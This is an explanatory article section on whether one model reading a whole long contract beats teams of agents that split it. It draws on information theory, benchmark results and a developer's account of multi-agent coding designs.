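In every design so far, designers divide the text and then try to recover the relations that the division hides. They can instead give the whole text to one agent, a *whole-document reader*. This agent has every section in its context window while it judges, so it reads all 28 pairs of sections in the contract and all 56 groups of three. A contract of 70,000 tokens fills only 7% of a 1-million-token context window.

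In theory, no team of workers with the same text can do better than an ideal reader of this kind. Whether splitting can still help depends on how far real models fall short of that ideal.

### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out the argument with three quantities. Y is the correct answer, C is the full context available to a single agent, and M is the set of messages that the agents in a team pass on. The messages come from the context, so M = g(C), where g may include random choices. Someone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M. A standard theorem called the *data processing inequality* then gives

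I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), or equivalently H(Y | M) ≥ H(Y | C).

Here I is the mutual information and H is the remaining uncertainty, as in the formula for the reporting loss.

The same holds for error rates. Suppose a composer gets the right answer from the messages 90% of the time. An agent with the full context could match that rate by writing the same messages itself and applying the composer's rule to them, and it may have a better method available.

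For the two contracts with different forum clauses, the workers' verdicts contain no information about the clash, while the full text settles the question.

The argument holds only if the messages depend entirely on text that the single agent also has. If a worker looks up the Singapore arbitration rules on the web, or if the document is too long and the single agent receives only part of it, the messages can contain something new.

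The single agent must also use its context perfectly. Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to get an answer out of a text. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information about its factors, but finding them can be beyond any computer. Similarly, the message "sections 2 and 7 conflict" adds no information for an agent that has the contract, but it saves the agent from searching for that pair among the 28 possible pairs.

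Tran and Kiela represent imperfect reading by replacing C with a degraded context C̃. The inequality still implies that C is at least as informative as the messages, but not that C̃ is. They therefore predict that teams will catch up with single agents as the context gets worse.

### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela gave every design the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning text a model generates before it answers, so that teams would not gain an advantage from doing more computation. The members of a team had to share the total that a single agent could use alone.

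They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions that each require several facts, FRAMES and MuSiQue. There were five kinds of team. The main one was sequential: a planner divides the question into steps, and each worker receives the results of the steps before it. In the others, workers solved subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered independently before a judge chose an answer. Average accuracy over the four models and two datasets was:

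| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

Teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning under any design. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though its lead over debate shrank to less than a point.

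Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens the single agent was always the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. An apparent exception in their detailed results is Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, where debate scored 45.8%, compared with 42.8% for the single agent and 43.6% for a single agent prompted to think longer. The published confidence interval for debate is entirely above the other two, but it is also above debate's own score, so the intervals may contain an error.

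The allowances were only upper limits. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used an average of 1,307 tokens and the debaters used 4,061. The comparison is less exact for Gemini, because Google's setting is a guide that the model can exceed. Without any limit, the newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

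These experiments are weak evidence about splitting a document, because they divided only the reasoning. Every worker had the full question, and the models answered from what they had learned in training rather than from a document. In a contract review, each worker would also lack most of the text, which should make the single agent's advantage larger.

The test of degraded context has a similar limit. The researchers damaged the model's own thinking before it wrote its final answer, rather than damaging a source text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in Qwen3's thinking with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the single agent scored 20.0% and the team 22.5%. Inserting irrelevant sentences is closer to what a reader faces in a long contract. The single agent stayed ahead even with 30 of them, but a hundred pages contain far more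 than 30 sentences.

### When length does more harm than splitting

The opposing case starts from the fact that a model can have a clause in its context and still not use it. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* weighs this loss against the losses from splitting. It takes negative logarithms of the three factors in a system's score, which turns their product into a sum:

L_system = L_task + L_aggregator + L_model

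When a document is split among sub-agents, losses come from the format in which they return their results, from merging those results, and from the sub-agents' own mistakes. A single reader has no split and no merging, so its only losses come from the length of the input.

The paper proves that splitting gives a lower loss than a single reader once the text is long enough, if two assumptions hold. The single reader's loss must grow faster than linearly with the length of the text, and the split system's loss must grow at most linearly. Suppose that T is the length in units of 100,000 tokens, the single reader's loss is 0.05T², and the split system's loss is 0.3 + 0.1T.

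| Length | Single reader's share of the ideal score | Split system's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 95% | 67% |
| 365,000 tokens | 51% | 51% |
| 600,000 tokens | 17% | 41% |

The proof shows only that such a crossover exists, and both systems may perform poorly at that point. For cross-section defects, the crossover can require a very long document. If workers return only verdicts, L_task is already very large in a short contract, and reading smaller chunks more carefully doesn't reduce it.

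The paper's tests at 128,000 tokens included tasks on both sides of this trade-off. The split scores below are the best from seven chunk sizes, which slightly favours splitting.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find a number by rank, such as the second smallest | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
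| Answer open questions about a text | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Identify a speaker whose name is hidden in a script | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Splitting scored much higher on the first two tasks, where each chunk can contribute its own partial result. It didn't help on the hidden-speaker task, because the clues lie in how several characters talk to and about one another. Shrinking the chunks to 1,000 tokens cut Llama's score on this task sharply, to 4%. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens didn't change the scores on this task at either chunk size tested, and with 16,000-token chunks it lowered Llama's score on the open questions from 63 to 54.

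All these models date from 2024, and some of the losses came from weak models close to their limits. Even then, the larger GPT-4o looked up every key correctly with the whole text in its context. So the length at which splitting starts to help depends heavily on the model.

### How well current models use a long text

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most relevant measurements for cross-section defects. In one task, an agent receives 700 memos containing 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects. Fifteen memos contain a claim that conflicts with the others, and none of these conflicts is visible in a single memo. For example, in one memo Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, in another her class is on Monday at 9 a.m., and in a third the Algebra 101 teacher is scheduled for Friday at 2 p.m.

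The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol all the memos directly and also tried it with several *harnesses*, programs that manage a model's context and tools:

| How GPT-5.6 Sol read the memos | Found exactly the right 15 | Cost per instance |
|---|---|---|
| All memos in its context | 44% | $1.17 |
| Recursive language model | 92% | $7.23 |
| mini-swe-agent, with files and a command line | 100% | $0.58 |

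The direct reader did better than 44% may suggest. If it found each conflicting memo independently and made no false accusations, it would have to find each one about 95% of the time to find all 15 in 44% of cases. That might satisfy a user who wants most of the contradictions in a document, but it would not satisfy one who needs all of them.

With mini-swe-agent, the same model can write scripts and keep intermediate results outside its context. Pham and colleagues describe an efficient approach in which the model reads the memos once, puts their statements in a table or graph of relationships, and checks combinations of facts against it. File access alone doesn't explain the perfect score, because OpenCode, another harness with files and a command line, lowered the result to 10%. The memos are synthetic and state simple relationships, so they are easier to put in a table than legal clauses.

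A second task was to find every pair of programs that behave identically in a set of 200. Only five of the 19,900 possible pairs were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly those five in 44% of cases when it had all the programs in its context, and in 52% with the best harness. When the task was to search 120,000 tokens of documents for people who satisfy several conditions, the direct reader scored 58% and mini-swe-agent 42%. Other models were much weaker as direct readers. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% across all four tasks in the benchmark, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.5% for GLM-5.3.

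Accuracy also depends on where a fact appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. On questions that depend on one supporting sentence, all three were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle of the input, even though the inputs had only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A model needs at least two passages to find a contradiction, and it can miss any of them. If it has an independent 90% chance of using each relevant passage, it has an 81% chance of using both passages in a pair and a 73% chance of using all three in the delivery conflict.

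*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It averaged each model's results over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then over all lengths up to 1 million, with the longest texts counting most. The second score was on average 24.3% lower than the first, but only 8.5% lower for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the average decline comes from models with smaller context windows, for which the test software cut out the middle of the text.

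The losses also differed by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving planted items fell from 85.0 to 49.7, which implies an average of about 45 between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. Its score for learning a task from examples in the text stayed at 98. Reading a contract is closer to the retrieval task, since the reader has to connect exact wording in distant places.

Difficulty depends on the task as well as the length of the document. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that can find a single clause in a long contract may therefore still miss a conflict between two clauses.

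Long inputs can also lead models to invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median accuracy loss at the greater length was 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost none. Most models also invented answers more often about things the documents didn't mention. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

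### What a cheaper split gives up

A split system may be good enough for its price even if a whole-document reader is more accurate. SPD-RAG, Akay and colleagues' system, which assigns a separate worker to search each document, reached 85.4% of the single reader's average score at about 38% of its cost.

Most of that saving came from using a cheaper model for the workers. SPD-RAG used only 19% fewer tokens per question than the single reader, about 206,000 compared with 255,000. It was slower, taking 55 seconds per question compared with 46.

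The average score gives credit for partly correct answers, so it may understate the loss for a review. SPD-RAG answered 18.6% of the questions perfectly, and the single reader answered 31.4% perfectly. The gap in average scores was larger on academic papers, where SPD-RAG scored 60.0 and the single reader 78.8, than on financial reports, where they scored 56.9 and 61.0. The orchestrator's vague lists of facts for technical papers may explain much of the gap on academic papers.

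The test was fairly easy for the single reader because the longest inputs filled only about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window. Akay and colleagues expect their system to compare better on much longer inputs.

### Workers for sections, one reader for relations

A system doesn't have to choose between short contexts and complete coverage. For the eight-section contract, a mixed design could work as follows:

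1. Five workers read their own sections and look for local defects, such as wrong sums and illegal clauses.
2. At the same time, one agent reads the whole contract and looks only for conflicts between sections.
3. A composer merges the six returns into one report.

To compare this design's token use with that of other designs, assume a contract of 70,000 tokens, instructions of 500 tokens per agent, and returns of half a page, or about 350 tokens, each. The five workers together read 70,000 + 5 × 500 = 72,500 tokens. The whole-document reader reads 70,500, and the composer reads 500 + 6 × 350 = 2,600. The total is 145,600.

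| Design | Input tokens | Pairs read together | Groups of three read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five workers and a composer | 74,750 | 3 of 28 | 0 of 56 |
| One whole-document reader | 70,500 | 28 of 28 | 56 of 56 |
| Mixed design | 145,600 | 28 of 28 | 56 of 56 |
| Six overlapping workers and a composer | 215,600 | 28 of 28 | 24 of 56 |

The agents in the mixed design together read about twice as much text as a single reader and a third less than the six overlapping workers. Local defects are usually easier to find, so the five workers could use a cheaper model. If that model costs a quarter as much per token, the mixed design's input costs 29% more than the single reader's. These figures assume that each agent reads its text once, and they leave out the tokens that the agents write while thinking, which can cost more than the input.

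The case for this design is inferred from results on its two halves. Workers with short contexts avoid the losses that come with length, and the whole-document reader avoids those that come from splitting. The two kinds of system also make different mistakes. In one of Tran and Kiela's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly, while at least one of the single agent and the sequential team answered 461 correctly. However, a second attempt by the single agent would also have added some correct answers, and a real system would need a way to tell which of two answers is right.

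The added reader won't catch every contradiction, since even capable models given Fukui's whole documents missed 20.6% to 38.1% of the planted ones. A second pass could find more, and if its misses were independent of the first pass's, the two together would miss between 4% and 15%. But two runs of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The workers could also help the reader decide what to compare. If each of the eight sections yields 20 records of extracted facts at about 60 tokens each, the records total about 9,600 tokens. The reader could have these in its context alongside the full contract. Two records about where disputes are resolved would prompt it to compare the forum clauses, and it could check the exact wording immediately. This adds 14% to the reader's input and makes the reader wait for the workers. If the workers also return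 verdicts, several verdicts of "sound" might make the reader less suspicious, so it would be safer to pass on only the facts.

In the basic version the composer has no contract text, so it should send doubtful conflicts back to the whole-document reader. It also shouldn't doubt a reported conflict just because none of the five workers mentioned it.

### Many readers and a single writer

Software companies face the same problem when agents write code. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026), published ten months after the post that argued against multi-agent systems, reported that Cognition had found some designs that work. In these, several agents contribute analysis but only one makes changes, so in the Flappy Bird example the same agent would draw both the bird and the background.

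In one of the designs, a review loop, Devin writes a proposed change to a program and a separate agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs in it. According to Yan, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe. The two agents often go through several rounds before a person looks at the result.

This works best when the reviewer starts without any of the writer's context. Yan gives two reasons. The writer may have worked for hours and filled its context with old commands and abandoned ideas, which can worsen its judgement. A new reader has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an instruction that the writer followed, such as a user's request for something insecure.

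A code reviewer with a clean context starts with only the changed lines, but unlike a worker given one part of a contract, it can open the rest whenever it needs to. The agent that wrote the code then decides which of the reported bugs to fix, using its knowledge of the user's instructions, which the reviewer lacks.

Cognition's other design, the "smart friend", lets a cheaper model consult a more capable one. Cognition found it best to give the more capable model a copy of the cheaper model's full context instead of a selection, and to have the cheaper model ask broad questions such as "what should I do?" A narrow question limits the answer to what the cheaper model has already identified as important, much as a narrow question from the coordinator did in *TeamGym*. But the cheaper model has to recognize when to consult the other. SWE-1.5, Cognition's own model, wasn't good enough at this,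 while pairs of leading models from different companies worked well.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large projects among other copies of Devin. Yan reports that agents wrongly assumed they shared information with the agents they had started, and didn't pass on messages meant for others in the team unless the company specifically worked on this. Yan's list of unsolved problems includes how an agent can report a discovery that should change what the other agents are doing, which is also a problem for the worker that reads the arbitration clause.

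All of this comes from a developer's account of its own product. Yan doesn't report the rate of false alarms, how many bugs the reviewer missed, or how it compares with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens. The figure of two bugs per change shows that a second reading finds bugs, but not that a separate agent is the best way to do that reading.

### Text longer than any context window

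A model that can take in 1 million tokens can't read a 3-million-token document all at once. If two related passages are placed at random, an agent that receives only the first third of the document has both about one time in nine. The data-processing argument also no longer favours the single agent, because the workers' messages can contain facts from text that the single agent never received.

The designer then has to go back to the earlier repairs. Extracting facts takes far less reading than using overlapping parts, which requires at least 9 million tokens. The workers read 3 million tokens, and if their records are a twentieth as long as the text, one agent can read all 150,000 tokens of records. That agent can look for relations across the whole document and open the original passages when two records seem to conflict. It still can't find a conflict if a worker has left out one of the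 facts, and systems that read a long text in slices and carry notes forward have the same limitation.

At 20 million tokens, the same records alone would fill a 1-million-token window, and the system would have to compress them again. To do this, SPD-RAG groups the most similar returns into batches of up to 750,000 tokens, merges each batch, and repeats until one text remains. Grouping by similarity would probably bring two returns about dispute forums together early, before either had been shortened much. But in the tests by Akay and colleagues, the returns always fitted into one batch, so the repeated merging never ran.

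Sometimes a person can make the document short enough for one reader by choosing which parts matter. In a large set of contracts, most of the text may be price lists, technical drawings and standard forms. One reader could read all the definitions, obligations and dispute clauses in full, while workers check the rest for local defects and return the figures and dates that the main terms refer to. This covers every relation among the main terms, but the workers could still miss a contradiction between two price lists.
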